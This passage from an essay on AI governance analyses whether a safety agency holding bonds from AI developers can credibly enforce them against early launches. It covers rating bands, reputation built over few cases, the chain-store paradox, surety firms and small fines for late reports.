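Li also finds that when a rating system sorts borrowers into bands, each borrower gets the terms that suit the least reliable member of its band. Suppose an auditor graded safety agencies by how often they collected after a breach, with one grade for 80 to 100 per cent and another for 50 to 80 per cent. If the finding applied to agencies, developers would treat one in the top band as if it collected 80 per cent of the time. They would expect a $100 million bond to cost them $80 million after a breach, which is enough to deter a launch worth $60 million. An agency that collected 79 per cent of the time would fall into the lower band, and developers would expect a penalty of only $50 million.

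The model covers a single contract, so nobody can build a reputation. Li contrasts it with earlier studies of repeated relationships, in which the value of continuing the relationship can sustain credibility and private information does affect the best contract. A strict agency might therefore earn trust gradually by enforcing its first few bonds, if it gets the opportunity.

### A handful of developers

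There may be few such opportunities in AI. Only six companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Suppose five developers post bonds, each is seriously tempted to launch early once every two years, and the bonds deter nine attempts in ten. The agency would then see one breach every four years on average. An official who led it for four years might decide only once whether to enforce a bond, and would face all the drawbacks of being strict while a successor enjoyed most of the benefit.

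Each decision would also make up a large share of the agency's record. In the earlier model, an early launch is worthwhile if the chance of a complete waiver is above 40 per cent. Two waivers in the first four breaches would put the agency's waiver rate at 50 per cent, which is above that threshold. An agency with 400 past cases could grant a few unwise waivers without much effect on what developers expected. Having few cases gives the agency a reason to take each one seriously, but it also means there are fewer future cases in which a reputation for firmness would help. Developers may not treat the cases as comparable, since the agency can explain almost any waiver for a leading company as exceptional.

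Reputation would be even less likely to prevent waivers if the bonds had a known end date. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) discusses this problem as the chain-store paradox. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and a competitor considers entering each town in turn. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the market, but it might deter later competitors. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain will not fight there. Everybody knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town cannot deter entry in the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. If a law created safety bonds for exactly three years, developers could reason about the agency in the same way. The argument is much weaker if nobody knows which case will be the last, or if developers suspect that the agency would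 enforce even at a loss.

An established trust company or surety could avoid some of these problems because it has clients in other industries. If it gave in to an AI developer, it might also lose business from builders and mining companies. But a record of collecting ordinary construction bonds may give a developer little evidence of whether the company would resist a government that wanted the country's leading AI business spared.

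The agency could also create more chances to show that it is strict. The bond might let it collect and keep $100,000 each time a developer filed a safety report late. Several such payments a year would show that the agency detects breaches and sends the notices. They would be weaker evidence that it would claim $100 million, because a developer is unlikely to threaten to withdraw its cooperation over $100,000.
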